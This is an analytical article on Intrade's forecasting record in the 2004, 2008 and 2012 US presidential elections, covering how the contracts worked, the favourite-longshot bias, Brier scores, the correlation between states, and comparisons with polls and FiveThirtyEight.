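# Intrade's forecasting record in the US presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012

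## How Intrade's election contracts worked and how their forecasts are scored

Intrade was an online exchange in Dublin where people traded contracts on future events for real money. During the US presidential campaigns of 2004, 2008 and 2012, journalists and researchers read the prices of its election contracts as running estimates of each candidate's chances. In 2004 its election contracts also went by the name TradeSports. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) describes Intrade as the "politics-only subsidiary" of TradeSports, a larger exchange that also took sports bets. After the US futures regulator sued, Intrade closed the accounts of all US residents in December 2012. It stopped all trading in March 2013, citing "financial irregularities" (quoted in Gandel, 2013, *Why Intrade failed*).

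### Contracts and prices

An Intrade contract was what economists call a winner-take-all contract, which paid $10 if a named event happened and nothing if it did not. Intrade quoted its price on a scale from 0 to 100, with each point worth ten cents. *Trading in presidential futures* (Ax, 2004) gives an example from the last days of the 2004 campaign, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election sold at about 55.5. The buyer paid $5.55, gaining $4.45 if Bush won and losing the $5.55 if he did not. Someone who expected Bush to lose could sell the contract without owning one first, gaining $5.55 if he lost and losing $4.45 if he won. Intrade made every trader deposit enough cash to cover their largest possible loss (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015, *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*), which for this seller was $4.45.

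Traders set the prices. A trader posted a bid to buy, or an offer to sell, a number of contracts at a chosen price. If an earlier order matched, the trade went through at once; otherwise the new order waited in a public list, the order book, until somebody took it. At any moment, a contract had two prices, the best bid and the best offer. On 29 September 2004, according to an NYU Journalism article, these were 66.1 and 66.8 for Bush's re-election, and 72 and 74 for Bush to win Ohio. Ten re-election contracts cost a buyer $66.80, while a trader who sold ten Ohio contracts at the bid had to set aside $28. Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, turns the two prices into a single forecast by taking their midpoint, or the last sale price if they are more than five points apart.

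Americans choose a president through the Electoral College. Each state has as many electoral votes as it has members of Congress, and the District of Columbia has three. Nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins the state. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 votes to become president, and can get them while losing the national popular vote. Intrade's contracts followed this system, so traders could bet on who would win the presidency, who would win each state, and whether a candidate or party would reach a given number of electoral votes, such as 270.

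The rules for a contract were sometimes incomplete. TradeSports listed a contract on Bush winning "the electoral votes of Maine", a state that can split its four votes. The contract traded for months before TradeSports decided that winning three of the four would be enough. Until then, the price reflected traders' guesses about how TradeSports would rule as well as how Maine would vote.

### Reading a price as a probability

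Suppose a trader thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning. A contract that pays $10 if the candidate wins is worth $6 to her on average, so she expects to profit by buying below $6 or selling above it. Other traders do the same with their own estimates, and the price settles where buying and selling balance. Rothschild describes this price as an aggregate of all the investors' beliefs.

It is less obvious what sort of aggregate the price is. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that nobody had shown the price to be the average belief, and he built a simple market in which it is not. His traders care only about expected gain, and each bets a fixed budget entirely on whichever side seems underpriced. At a price of 75, a dollar buys one and a third contracts on the event or four contracts against it, so the two sides can match only if three quarters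 of the money is on the event. A price of 75 therefore means that three quarters of the traders put the chance above 75%, and their average belief could be anywhere from about 56% to about 94%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with traders who dislike risk and so bet more the further the price is from what they believe. In their basic case a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q*, facing a price *π* (both *q* and *π* on a scale from 0 to 1), buys

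*x* = *y*(*q* − *π*) / (*π*(1 − *π*))

contracts, a negative number meaning a sale. Purchases must equal sales, so the *x*'s of all traders add up to zero, and if the rich and the poor hold the same range of beliefs this happens exactly when *π* is the average *q*. If they do not, the price is an average that gives wealthier traders more weight. Other attitudes to risk break the equality, but usually not by much: with moderately spread beliefs the gap is typically within a percentage point, and it is widest near 0 and 100.

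The reply seems to describe Intrade better, since few people bet their whole betting budget at the first price they like, and Manski offered his assumptions only as a baseline. But both arguments concern what traders believe. A price can match the traders' average belief exactly and still be a bad forecast if they are badly informed or share the same mistake.

### The favourite-longshot bias

Even well-informed traders may leave one systematic distortion in prices, which tend to be too low for likely outcomes and too high for unlikely ones. Horse-race bettors have known this pattern for decades as the favourite-longshot bias.

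Rothschild illustrates it with a trader who believes, sixty days before the election, that the Democrat has a 95% chance. She would break even on average at a price of 95. But trading costs her 1.5 cents on the dollar, her money will be tied up for two months, and she may find it hard to sell early, so she bids only about 85. The fee explains a small part of that ten-point gap. For the rest, she is demanding a return of about 10% in two months, which is a lot for waiting alone, so the example is best taken as showing the direction of the effect rather than its usual size.

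The same reluctance raises the price of longshots. A trader who thinks a candidate at 5 has no chance can sell the contract, but few will bother because they must lock up $9.50 to make 50 cents. Page and Clemen (2013) likewise find that, given the time value of money, only traders with a fairly low discount rate can earn excess returns from such mispricing.

Fees also bias prices. In *Five Open Questions*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz consider an event with a true chance of 3% and suppose that trading costs keep out everyone except those who put the chance above 5% or below 1%. A buyer has to overestimate the chance by a factor of 1.67, while a seller has to underestimate it by a factor of three. The first mistake is probably more common, so buyers outnumber sellers and the price rises. By 2012, however, Intrade charged a flat $5 a month, according to *The extent of price misalignment in prediction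 markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2014). A flat fee should not change what an existing customer is willing to bid, so idle deposits and taste for risk should explain more of the bias in that year.

Rothschild's argument about taste is that many people enjoy the longshot more when two bets have the same expected value. In the models in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, traders with little aversion to risk also pull prices towards 50, but very cautious traders push them away from it, so theory alone does not settle the direction of the bias. Early evidence from TradeSports pointed to the usual bias. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared its contracts on the S&P 500 share index with ordinary options on the same index in Chicago. In July 2003, with the index at 985, TradeSports traders were bidding 5 and asking 8 for a contract that paid if the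 index ended the year below 600. The Chicago options implied a price of about 1.

Researchers can correct for this bias with a formula that moves prices away from 50. The debiased price is a different forecast from the price shown on Intrade's site, and a fair account of the exchange's record has to distinguish between them.

### Calls, Brier scores and calibration

The simplest way to score the state contracts is to count correct calls. The candidate whose contract is priced above 50 in a state at a stated time is treated as the predicted winner, which gives 51 calls including the District of Columbia. Anyone can check these against the results. The measure is crude because most states are safe for one party, and a correct call at a price of 51 counts the same as one at 99.

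The Brier score also depends on how confident the forecasts were. It is the average, over all states, of the squared difference between a candidate's forecast probability of winning and the result, counted as 1 if the candidate won and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Prices of 55 and 95 for a state's eventual winner are both correct calls, but the squared difference is (1 − 0.55)², or 0.2025, at 55 and (1 − 0.95)², or 0.0025, at 95.

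| Price of the eventual winner | State call | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | right | 0.0025 |
| 85 | right | 0.0225 |
| 55 | right | 0.2025 |
| 50 | none | 0.2500 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.9025 |

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so any score above that is worse than a know-nothing guess. The table also shows how the favourite-longshot bias worsens the score. If forty safe states trade at 85 when they should trade at 95, the number of correct calls stays the same, but the average score over 51 contests rises by about 0.016, a noticeable penalty when most of the contests are easy.

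Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning a state. A forecaster who says 80% has an expected squared error of 0.16. Saying 95% raises it to 0.1825, because the rare miss adds such a large error, and saying 55% raises it to 0.2225. Without squaring, the forecaster would do better to exaggerate, since the expected error is 0.32 for saying 80% and only 0.20 for saying 100%. Rothschild prefers the squared error for this reason.

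Forecasts are well calibrated when outcomes occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 80% of all contracts that trade near 80 should pay out. Calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily informative, since someone who gives both candidates a 50% chance in every state is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of who will win. Calibration is also hard to check with few elections, because a handful of contracts near 80 could easily all pay out, or mostly fail to, by luck.

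Intrade's scores mean little without rivals' scores on the same contests, and three rivals matter. Nate Silver launched the website FiveThirtyEight in March 2008. It combined polls, weighted by pollster, sample size and date, with demographic and historical data, then simulated the election 10,000 times to get each candidate's probability of winning. The Iowa Electronic Markets (IEM), a research exchange at the University of Iowa with a $500 limit on each trader's position, ran winner-take-all contracts on the national popular vote rather than the Electoral College. It also ran vote-share contracts, which pay in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote, so their prices forecast that share rather than the chance of winning. Betfair, a London betting exchange, offered practically the same contract as Intrade on the winner of the presidency, but its customers traded in odds and paid a commission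 on winnings instead of a monthly fee.

### Why 51 states are not 51 tests

If a candidate does better than expected in Ohio, he has probably done better than expected in Florida as well, because the economy, the debates and any shared error in the polls affect every state. TradeSports prices in August 2004 reflected this correlation. *Fun with Information Markets* (2004) lists Bush at 50.1 to win Florida, 55.4 to win Ohio, and 47.1 to win both. If the two states were independent, the price for both should have been about 28, the product of the other two treated as percentages. The actual prices implied a 94% chance that Bush would win Ohio if he won Florida, and an 89% chance that the two states would go the same way.

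The economist Ray Fair took the idea to its limit. His *Interpreting the Predictive Uncertainty of Presidential Elections* (2006) treats the election as a draw from several possible national conditions, with uncertainty about which one will occur. Fair also assumes that the states can be ranked from safest to least safe for a candidate, and that if he wins one, he wins every safer one. The price of Florida and Ohio together would then equal the lower of the two states' prices, 50.1, and the actual price of 47.1 is far closer to this than to 28. Fair's *Predicting Electoral College Victory Probabilities from State Probability Data* reports that Intrade's prices on various contracts were quite close to what this ranking assumption implies. *Modeling a Presidential Prediction Market*, another analysis of Intrade's state prices, found that forecasters who ignore the links between states badly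 understate how widely the electoral-vote total can vary, and so become overconfident about who will win.

The links between states matter just as much for scoring. Suppose the same candidate trades at 80 in five close states, and 80% is exactly his chance in each. If the states were independent, he would win all five about a third of the time. If they always went the same way, he would win all five 80% of the time and lose all five the other 20%. In that case, five correct calls might be one lucky guess about the national result counted five times, and a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would still miss all five states in one election out of five.

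Rothschild grants that the state races are not independent, but he still sees value in the state contracts because each state's forecast is a separate decision about how to weigh the shared evidence. That is a fair point when two forecasters forecast the same states on the same day, because a national surprise affects both. It helps much less with calibration, because a national surprise can make sound probabilities look wrong or careless ones look right. Even for comparisons between forecasters, Rothschild treats his standard errors as a lower bound.

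## State-by-state calls in 2004, 2008 and 2012

### The three tallies

In 2004 the favourite on Intrade won in every state and in the District of Columbia. One trader saved all 51 prices at about 9 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 1 November, the night before the vote. Bush was above 50 in the 31 states he won and below 50 everywhere else. Rothschild also counts 51 correct calls on the eve of that election. In The Wall Street Journal during the 2008 campaign, however, Intrade put its 2004 record at 49 states right and Alaska wrong. That looks like a mix-up with Alaska's Senate race. Bush traded at 97 in the state the night before the 2004 vote, but Lisa Murkowski, the Republican who won the Senate seat, traded at 46.

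In 2008 Intrade called 49 of 51 contests correctly, missing Missouri and Indiana. At 5:04 p.m. on election day, it narrowly favored Barack Obama in Missouri and John McCain in Indiana, according to Abramson's *Using Intrade.com to Teach Campaign Strategies in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*. A map from the night before, in the blog post *Prediction Markets Review* (2008), has the same two errors. McCain won Missouri by 3,903 votes, or 0.13 percentage points, and Obama won Indiana by 28,391 votes, or 1.03 points, according to the *Official General Election Results for United States President*.

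Each of the two states had 11 electoral votes, so the errors cancelled out. Obama was the favourite in states worth 364 votes, and he received 365. The extra vote came from Nebraska, which awards some of its votes by congressional district. Obama won the district around Omaha, for which Intrade had no contract.

In 2012, Intrade's prices at 6:15 p.m. Eastern time on election day, shortly before the polls closed, favored the winner in 50 of 51 contests. The one miss was Florida, where Mitt Romney traded at 71.5 but Obama won by 74,309 votes, or 0.88 points, according to the Florida Department of State. Intrade's price favored the loser more strongly there than in either of its two misses in 2008. Florida did not decide the presidency. The Los Angeles Times' *It's official* (2012) reported that Obama already had 303 electoral votes before the state finished counting four days after the election.

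CNNMoney's *Betting on politics* (2011) used the 2004 and 2008 tallies to argue that Intrade was far more accurate than most single polls. On the morning of the 2012 election, Puzzanghera (2012) cited them in *Obama picked to win on political futures trading site* as an excellent track record. But most states vote for the same party in consecutive elections, so anyone could have scored well by predicting the same winner in each state as in the previous election.

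| Election | Time of Intrade prices | Intrade's correct calls | Intrade's misses | Correct calls from repeating the last map | Intrade's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Night before, about 9 p.m. Pacific | 51 | None | 48 | 3 |
| 2008 | Election day, 5:04 p.m. | 49 | Missouri, Indiana | 42 | 7 |
| 2012 | Election day, 6:15 p.m. Eastern | 50 | Florida | 49 | 1 |

Intrade's favourites won 150 of the 153 contests, only 11 more than a forecast that repeated the previous election's map would have called correctly. That gain understates what traders knew. Fourteen contests changed party over the three elections, and Intrade's favourites won 13 of them, all but Indiana in 2008, while repeating the last map would have missed all 14. Prices wrongly pointed to a change in only two contests, Missouri in 2008 and Florida in 2012.

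Intrade's misses were all in very close states. Seven of the 153 contests were decided by about one percentage point or less: Wisconsin, Iowa and New Mexico in 2004, Missouri, North Carolina and Indiana in 2008, and Florida in 2012. Intrade's favourite won four of these and lost three, about what chance would produce, and won all the other 146. The blog post *State market prescience* (2008) concedes that getting such close races right is mostly luck. The difference between the perfect score in 2004 and the two misses in 2008 is therefore very weak evidence that the traders had become better or worse.

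### How early the calls were right

States are easiest to call on election eve, when the polls are nearly final. On 2 October 2004, a month before the vote, Intrade's favourites were wrong in three states. Bush traded at 62.5 in Wisconsin and 53 in New Hampshire, both of which he lost, and at 35 in New Mexico, which he won. The other 48 calls were correct, the same number as you would get by assuming that every state would vote as it had in 2000. Intrade's entire improvement on that method in 2004 came in the last month.

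*State market prescience* reports that at any time in the two years before the 2008 vote, at least 41 of the favourites were eventual winners. At its lowest, that number was one fewer than the 2004 map would have got right. The blog post *2008 election* records that on 24 July Intrade had Florida, Indiana and North Carolina wrong and Missouri even. On 21 September the favourites' map gave Obama 273 electoral votes, the total he would get from the states John Kerry won in 2004 plus Iowa, New Mexico and Colorado. If those were the states it gave him, it had six states wrong.

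The financial crisis then moved prices towards Obama. On 24 September Republicans were clear favourites in Florida and slight favourites in Ohio, but by the day before the election Democrats were favourites in both. In the last four weeks the daily count of correct calls stayed between 49 and 51, and Obama's projected electoral vote total stayed between 353 and 375. Missouri and Indiana can account for that whole range, because his total is 353 without either state and 375 with both.

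In 2012 Intrade's state calls were more accurate at the end of September than on election day. The candidates it favoured on 30 September went on to win all eight of the main battleground states, including Florida. The first debate took place on 3 October, and by 7 October the Democrats' price for winning the presidency had fallen from 78.5 to 64. Romney became the favourite in Florida and remained so on election day, but Obama won the state.

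### Fewer misses than the prices implied

The prices also imply an expected number of wrong calls. If the underdog in a state trades at 30 and the price is a true probability, the favourite has a 30% chance of losing, so the state adds 0.3 to that number. On the Monday night before the 2004 election, the underdogs' prices in all 51 contests added up to 6.0 expected misses, but the favourite won every contest.

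The five closest contests, Iowa (where Kerry traded at 48.1), Ohio, Florida, Wisconsin and New Mexico, account for 2.2 of the six expected upsets. The next seven, from New Hampshire to Michigan, add 1.9. The 31 states where the underdog traded at 6 or less add another 1.1 in total. They include Texas and Utah, where Kerry traded at 4, although hardly anyone can have thought his chances in either state were as high as one in 25.

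The favourite-longshot bias therefore explains some of the gap. Rothschild's correction moves a price of 90 to about 98 and a price of 60 to about 66. Applied to the 2004 list, it lowers the expected number of misses from 6.0 to about 3.3, which is still above the actual number of zero. Economists fitted the correction to data that ran up to 2004, so that year is not a fully independent test of it.

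The links between states matter more. They leave the expected number of misses at six but make both very good and very bad maps more common. If the states were independent and every price exactly right, the chance of a perfect map in 2004 would have been about one in 1,200. A perfect map is much more likely, though still unlikely, under Fair's ranking assumption, by which a candidate who wins a state also wins every safer one. It then required only that Bush win Iowa, the state where he was most narrowly favoured, at 51.9, and lose Wisconsin, where he stood at 44. The chance of that is 51.9 minus 44, or about 8%, and rises to about 13% with corrected prices.

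The 2012 prices were also cautious. *2012 gwern notes* lists the opening price for every state on election day, and those prices imply 4.3 expected misses. There was one. Over the two elections, about ten misses were expected and one occurred. Underconfidence seems the most likely explanation for part of this gap, since there is independent evidence for the bias and it would lead to fewer misses than the prices imply. It is hard to say how much of the gap it explains, because the state results amount to only two independent observations, one per election.

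*Prediction Markets Review* argues that the 2008 errors fell where they should have, because Missouri was the Democratic-leaning state, and Indiana the Republican-leaning state, that traders thought most likely to switch. According to the post, if every favourite had won again, one would have to wonder whether it mattered how far a price was above or below 50.

### Fair's ranking test

The ranking assumption can be checked against Intrade's prices. If the states are ranked from a candidate's highest price to his lowest and their electoral votes are added in that order, the pivotal state is the one that brings his total to 270 or more. If he always wins states in price order, he becomes president exactly when he wins the pivotal state, so his national contract and his contract in that state should trade at the same price.

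On the Monday night in 2004, the end of Bush's list looked like this.

| State | Bush's price | Electoral votes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states above 60 | 74.9 or more | 227 | 227 |
| New Mexico | 60.0 | 5 | 232 |
| Florida | 55.9 | 27 | 259 |
| Ohio | 55.0 | 20 | 279 |
| Iowa | 51.9 | 7 | 286 |

The contract on Bush winning Ohio, the pivotal state, had last traded at 55, close to the 53.4 for his re-election. The midpoints between bid and offer were even closer, at 53.2 for Ohio and 53.3 for the presidency.

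The same comparison is possible on several later dates. Yale Daily News (2008) reports Fair's own check on election day that year, and the blog that published *State market prescience* has enough prices to make the comparison for two dates earlier that autumn. The 2012 row comes from gwern's list.

| Date | Pivotal state | Candidate | Price in pivotal state | National price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
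| 1 November 2004 | Ohio | Bush | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| 21 September 2008 | Colorado | Obama | 56 | Close to 50 |
| 6 October 2008 | Colorado | Obama | 69 | About 65 |
| 4 November 2008 | New Mexico | McCain | 10 | 8.7 |
| 6 November 2012 | Ohio | Obama | 65.5 | 65.8 |

The national price and the pivotal state's price matched closely but not perfectly. McCain led in the national contract for days after the Republican convention in September 2008, as the political scientist Christopher Wlezien pointed out to Yale Daily News. Yet according to *State market prescience*, the Democrat led on the map of state favourites on every day of the last sixteen months. While McCain led nationally, the two prices were therefore on opposite sides of 50.

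A close match also shows only that traders priced the contracts as if states fall in order, not that states actually do. Fair (2006) draws this distinction in *Interpreting the Predictive Uncertainty of Elections*. He found no such pricing in Intrade's contracts on the 2006 Senate elections, although the results did follow the price order exactly.

Only election results can test the assumption itself. Fair reports that in 2004 Bush won no state that ranked below one he lost. This follows automatically from the favourite winning in each of the 51 contests, so it is not additional evidence. The later elections are more informative. In 2012 the order held despite one wrong call. Obama's highest prices below 50 were 33 in Florida, which he won, and 23 in North Carolina, which he lost. In 2008 the order broke, because Obama lost Missouri but won Indiana, which ranked below it. This was the smallest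 break possible, a swap between two states on either side of the 50 line.

Keith Chen, Jonathan Ingersoll and Edward Kaplan, also at Yale, allowed for looser links between states in *Modeling a Presidential Prediction Market*. The paper compared three models using Intrade's 2004 prices and found that state prices moved together over time. A model with correlated random price movements described the full range of possible electoral-vote totals well. The simpler ranking model gave excellent predictions of the chance of winning the presidency. Chen told the Yale Daily News that Fair's model was "a special case" of theirs, which lets states respond differently according to geography and racial make-up.

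Forecasts based on state prices depend heavily on how closely the states are assumed to move together. The blog behind *State market prescience* ran 5,000 simulations of the 2008 race, using the volatility of each state's past prices and the correlations between them. On 21 September the simulations put Obama's chance of winning at least 269 electoral votes at 76.8%, while his national contract traded near 50. By 6 October the figures were close to 97% and about 65. The blogger suspected that the national price was too low. Obama won, but a single election can't show whether 97% or 65% was the better estimate. The simulations also assumed that the last month would be about as volatile as the previous three and that election-day prices would predict the result almost perfectly. Traders in the national contract apparently allowed for a larger shock common to all states, which is what the ranking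 assumption amounts to.

### Electoral-vote totals

Intrade also had contracts that paid one cent for each electoral vote a candidate won, so their price was a forecast of the average number of votes rather than of the most likely map. On the Monday night before the 2004 election, the contract for Bush last traded at 276, with a bid of 266 and an offer of 285. The states where he was the favourite added up to 286 votes, which was the number he won.

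The two numbers differ because the map gives all of a state's electoral votes to one candidate. Bush's price in Florida was 55.9, so the map gives him all 27 of the state's votes, but they add only 15.1 to his average. Multiplying each state's votes by Bush's price there and adding the results gives 273, close to the 276 at which the contract traded.

The pattern was the same in 2012. The electoral-vote contract for Obama opened at 291 on election day, and Puzzanghera reported 294 that morning. Giving each state to its favourite put Obama at 303, and he won 332 because he also carried Florida. Weighting each state's electoral votes by Obama's price there gives about 283, lower than the contract, partly because of the favourite-longshot bias. His price in California, for instance, was only 95, which takes nearly three votes off the total even though he was certain to win the state. The contracts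 were not always consistent either. Puzzanghera's figure for Romney was 235, so the two candidates' totals add up to 529 rather than 538.

A leader's average can be higher than his total on the map. On 21 September 2008 Obama had 273 votes on the map but averaged 283 in the blog's simulations, because he had more to gain than to lose from close states changing hands. McCain led by less than five points in the prices for Nevada, Ohio and Virginia, which had 38 votes between them, while Obama's least secure state was Colorado, with nine votes and a price of 56.

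## Probability scores against polls and FiveThirtyEight

### What counts as a fair test

Whether election markets beat polls depends partly on how the polls are processed first. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (2008), by Berg, Nelson and Rietz, who help run the IEM, used polls with almost no adjustment. It compared 964 national polls from the five presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with the price of the IEM's vote-share contracts on each poll's last day of interviews, leaving undecided voters and minor candidates out of both. The price was closer to the final result 74% of the time. Its average error was 1.82 percentage points, against 3.37 for the polls. More than 100 days before the vote, the errors were 2.65 and 4.49. Using an average of the last five polls made little difference.

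Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accepted these figures but rejected the test. A poll asks how people would vote today, while a price is a forecast for November. Early poll leads usually shrink, and summer polls tend to understate the vote of the party in the White House. A forecaster who knows this can allow for it. For each of the last 200 days of a campaign, Erikson and Wlezien fitted a line to polls and results from earlier elections, going back to 1952:

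*V* = *α* + *βP*

*P* is the incumbent party candidate's share in the latest polls, minus 50, and *V* is that candidate's share of the final vote, minus 50. Two hundred days before the election, *β* is below 0.4, and it rises to about 0.8 by election day. If the incumbent party leads 60 to 40 with 200 days left, *P* is 10 and the formula projects less than 54% of the vote, plus *α*.

Treated this way, the polls had an average error of 2.13 points, against 2.41 for IEM prices. Averaging a week of projections cut the polls' error to 1.7 points. Erikson and Wlezien also turned the projections into probabilities of winning the popular vote. These were closer to the outcome than the IEM's winner-take-all prices on 87% of days in the four elections from 1992 to 2004. Traders seem to have expected more late upsets than past campaigns justified.

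The 87% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from only four outcomes and a forecast that gives the eventual winner a higher probability always scores better. The study also covers the small-stakes IEM rather than Intrade, which Erikson and Wlezien thought was arguably the more efficient market. But their main point is sound. Berg and colleagues used raw polls because forecasters disagree about how to adjust them and because the public sees them in that form. Their comparison is therefore useful to a newspaper reader, but it can't show that traders know anything a careful reader of polls doesn't.

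Peter McCluskey, the trader who saved Intrade's 2004 prices, compared them on his blog Bayesian Investor with the poll-tracking site electoral-vote.com. The site's final map had the wrong winner in Ohio, Florida, Iowa and Hawaii and showed ties in New Mexico and New Hampshire, while Intrade's favourites won all six states. This is weak evidence that Intrade beat the polls, because the map was only one site's reading of them and gave no probabilities to score. McCluskey thought that other readings had probably done better.

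### FiveThirtyEight in 2008

Rothschild objected that Erikson and Wlezien had corrected the polls for their known biases but had left the favourite-longshot bias in the prices. His study of 2008 corrected both. For prices he used a formula that Andrew Leigh, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz had estimated from presidential betting between 1880 and 2004:

debiased price = Φ(1.64 · Φ⁻¹(price))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. For a price of 85, Φ⁻¹(0.85) is 1.036. Multiplying by 1.64 gives 1.700, and Φ(1.700) is 0.955, so 85 becomes about 95.5. The same steps turn 15 into about 4.5 and leave 50 unchanged.

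Rothschild followed 74 races over the last 130 days of the campaign: the presidential contest in all 50 states and 24 Senate races. FiveThirtyEight did not answer his request for its past forecasts, so he used 14 sets of its presidential forecasts that he and McCluskey had happened to save, along with 19 sets for the Senate. He also built a simpler poll-based forecast that he could calculate for every day.

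Intrade and FiveThirtyEight picked different favourites in only 25 of 1,156 paired forecasts, so counting correct calls hardly separated them. FiveThirtyEight's squared error was slightly lower on average than that of Intrade's raw prices, which did relatively worse late in the campaign because they stayed too low in safe states. Debiased Intrade prices did better than FiveThirtyEight. In the presidential races, their advantage was statistically significant until mid-September and small afterwards, and it was clearest in uncertain races. In the Senate races, it was not significant.

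The early advantage rests on very little FiveThirtyEight data. Only 268 of the 1,156 paired forecasts date from before Labor Day, 1 September. Each presidential set covers 50 states and each Senate set covers 24 races, so the 268 forecasts amount to two presidential sets and seven Senate sets. Two presidential sets from one campaign are too few to show that traders are generally better than a polling model in the summer.

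Rothschild also estimated the best weights for combining the two forecasts. Across all the paired forecasts, the coefficients were 0.98 for debiased Intrade and 0.85 for FiveThirtyEight. Only Intrade's was significant at the 5% level, and he suggested that a joint forecast might be just as accurate without the polls. That reading is too strong, because the two coefficients are nearly the same size and FiveThirtyEight's only narrowly misses the threshold.

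Both forecasts were too cautious in 2008. About 15% of candidates given an 80 to 90% chance should have lost, but only 7% did in FiveThirtyEight's forecasts and 11% in debiased Intrade's. Rothschild calculates that the best multiplier for 2008 would have been 2.72 instead of 1.64. It would have turned a price of 85 into 99.8, but it would also have turned Obama's mid-September price of 14 in North Carolina, a state he won, into 0.2. The larger multiplier was calculated after the results were known, and nearly all the uncertain races that year went to the Democrats. They won seven of the nine races decided by five points or less.

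### Eight states before the financial crisis and after

McCluskey published some of the 2008 forecasts on Bayesian Investor. He listed eight states where Intrade and FiveThirtyEight disagreed on at least one of four dates, or where both were wrong in July: Colorado, Florida, Indiana, Missouri, Nevada, North Carolina, Ohio and Virginia. Obama won all of them except Missouri. The forecasts had these average Brier scores.

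| Date in 2008 | Intrade, raw | Intrade, debiased | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 0.258 | 0.277 | 0.320 |
| 22 August | 0.304 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 14 September | 0.391 | 0.472 | 0.534 |
| 1 October | 0.212 | 0.197 | 0.137 |

On the first three dates, every score is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% in every state would score, although Intrade's scores are better than FiveThirtyEight's. In Virginia, for example, Obama traded at 52.3 on Intrade on 22 August, while FiveThirtyEight gave him a 36% chance. Both then overreacted to John McCain's rise after the Republican convention, FiveThirtyEight more than Intrade. On 14 September, FiveThirtyEight gave Obama 22% in Virginia, while he traded at 42 on Intrade. FiveThirtyEight recovered faster, and by 1 October it gave him 79% in Virginia, compared with 59 on Intrade.

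On each of the first three dates, Intrade gave Obama a better chance than FiveThirtyEight did in all eight states, and on 1 October it gave him a worse chance in seven. Since he won seven of the eight, the scores mostly reflect which forecaster was more optimistic about him that day, so the states do not provide eight independent comparisons. McCluskey concluded that Intrade was slightly better in close states until at least mid-September, and that FiveThirtyEight was at least as good, and more decisive, after that.

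Debiasing made Intrade's scores worse on the first three dates, because the favourite went on to lose in many of these states. It helps in the much larger number of contests where the favourite wins easily.

### Brier scores in 2012 and 2004

Gwern Branwen and Luke Muehlhauser made the fullest comparison for 2012. Branwen compiled Intrade's opening prices from election day, and the two scored Intrade against several forecasters who had published final probabilities for every state. Besides Silver, these included the political scientists Drew Linzer and Simon Jackman, the team of Jay DeSart and Thomas Holbrook, and Sam Wang and Andrew Ferguson of the Princeton Election Consortium, a poll-based forecasting site. As a baseline, Branwen and Muehlhauser also scored a forecast that gave a 100% probability to each state voting as it had in 2008.

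| Forecast | States | Presidency | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linzer | 0.004 | 0.000 | None |
| Wang and Ferguson | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Silver | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.045 |
| Jackman | 0.010 | 0.007 | None |
| DeSart and Holbrook | 0.016 | 0.013 | None |
| Intrade | 0.028 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Repeating 2008 | 0.039 | 0.000 | None |

Intrade's state score was about three times Silver's and much closer to the score for repeating the 2008 map than to Linzer's. Intrade also ranked behind all five poll-based forecasts on a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

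The presidency column is weak evidence because it scores a single event. Obama opened at 65.8 on Intrade, which gives a squared error of 0.117, while Wang and Ferguson scored a perfect zero by putting his chance at 100%. Overcoming Bias' *Was Intrade being manipulated over the last month?* reports that rival betting sites put his chance 8 to 15 points higher over the last two days, which is better evidence that Intrade's price was too low.

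In the Senate races, Intrade nearly matched Silver. Both were badly wrong about North Dakota, where Silver gave the winning Democrat an 8% chance and Intrade gave her 15.5%, while Wang and Ferguson gave her 75%. That race accounts for more than half of Silver's score and over two fifths of Intrade's.

Florida had a similar effect on the state scores. Obama opened there at 33, so the squared error was 0.67², or 0.449. That adds 0.009 to an average over 51 contests, nearly a third of Intrade's total. At the evening price, with Mitt Romney at 71.5, Florida would have added 0.010. Silver gave Obama a 50.3% chance of winning the state, so it added only about 0.005 to his score.

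Correcting for the favourite-longshot bias improves Intrade's overall score from 0.028 to 0.022, which is still more than twice Silver's. The correction makes the Florida miss worse, lowering Obama's opening price from 33 to 23.5 and raising the state's contribution to the score from 0.009 to 0.011, but it helps in nearly every other state. Without Florida, the debiased prices would score 0.011 and Silver 0.004, so neither the bias nor the single wrong call explains the whole gap.

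Much of the rest comes from five states that Obama won.

| State | Obama's price on Intrade | Silver's probability for Obama |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 55.6 | 80 |
| Virginia | 58 | 79 |
| New Hampshire | 64.9 | 85 |
| Ohio | 65.5 | 91 |
| Iowa | 66.3 | 84 |

Traders and Silver agreed on the favourite in all five states but disagreed about how far to trust the polls. The polls were accurate enough in each, as would be expected if any polling error was shared across states. Had Romney carried these five states and Florida, Intrade would have scored better than Silver, at about 0.045 to his 0.075. Silver clearly forecast the actual election better, but much of his lead came from being rightly confident about a single question, whether the polls were wrong nationwide.

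Intrade's prices saved on the night before the 2004 election give a Brier score of 0.032. This is worse than its 2012 score, even though its 2004 map had no errors and its 2012 map had one.

| Election | Correct calls | Raw prices | Debiased prices | Repeating the last map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 51 | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.059 |
| 2012 | 50 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.039 |

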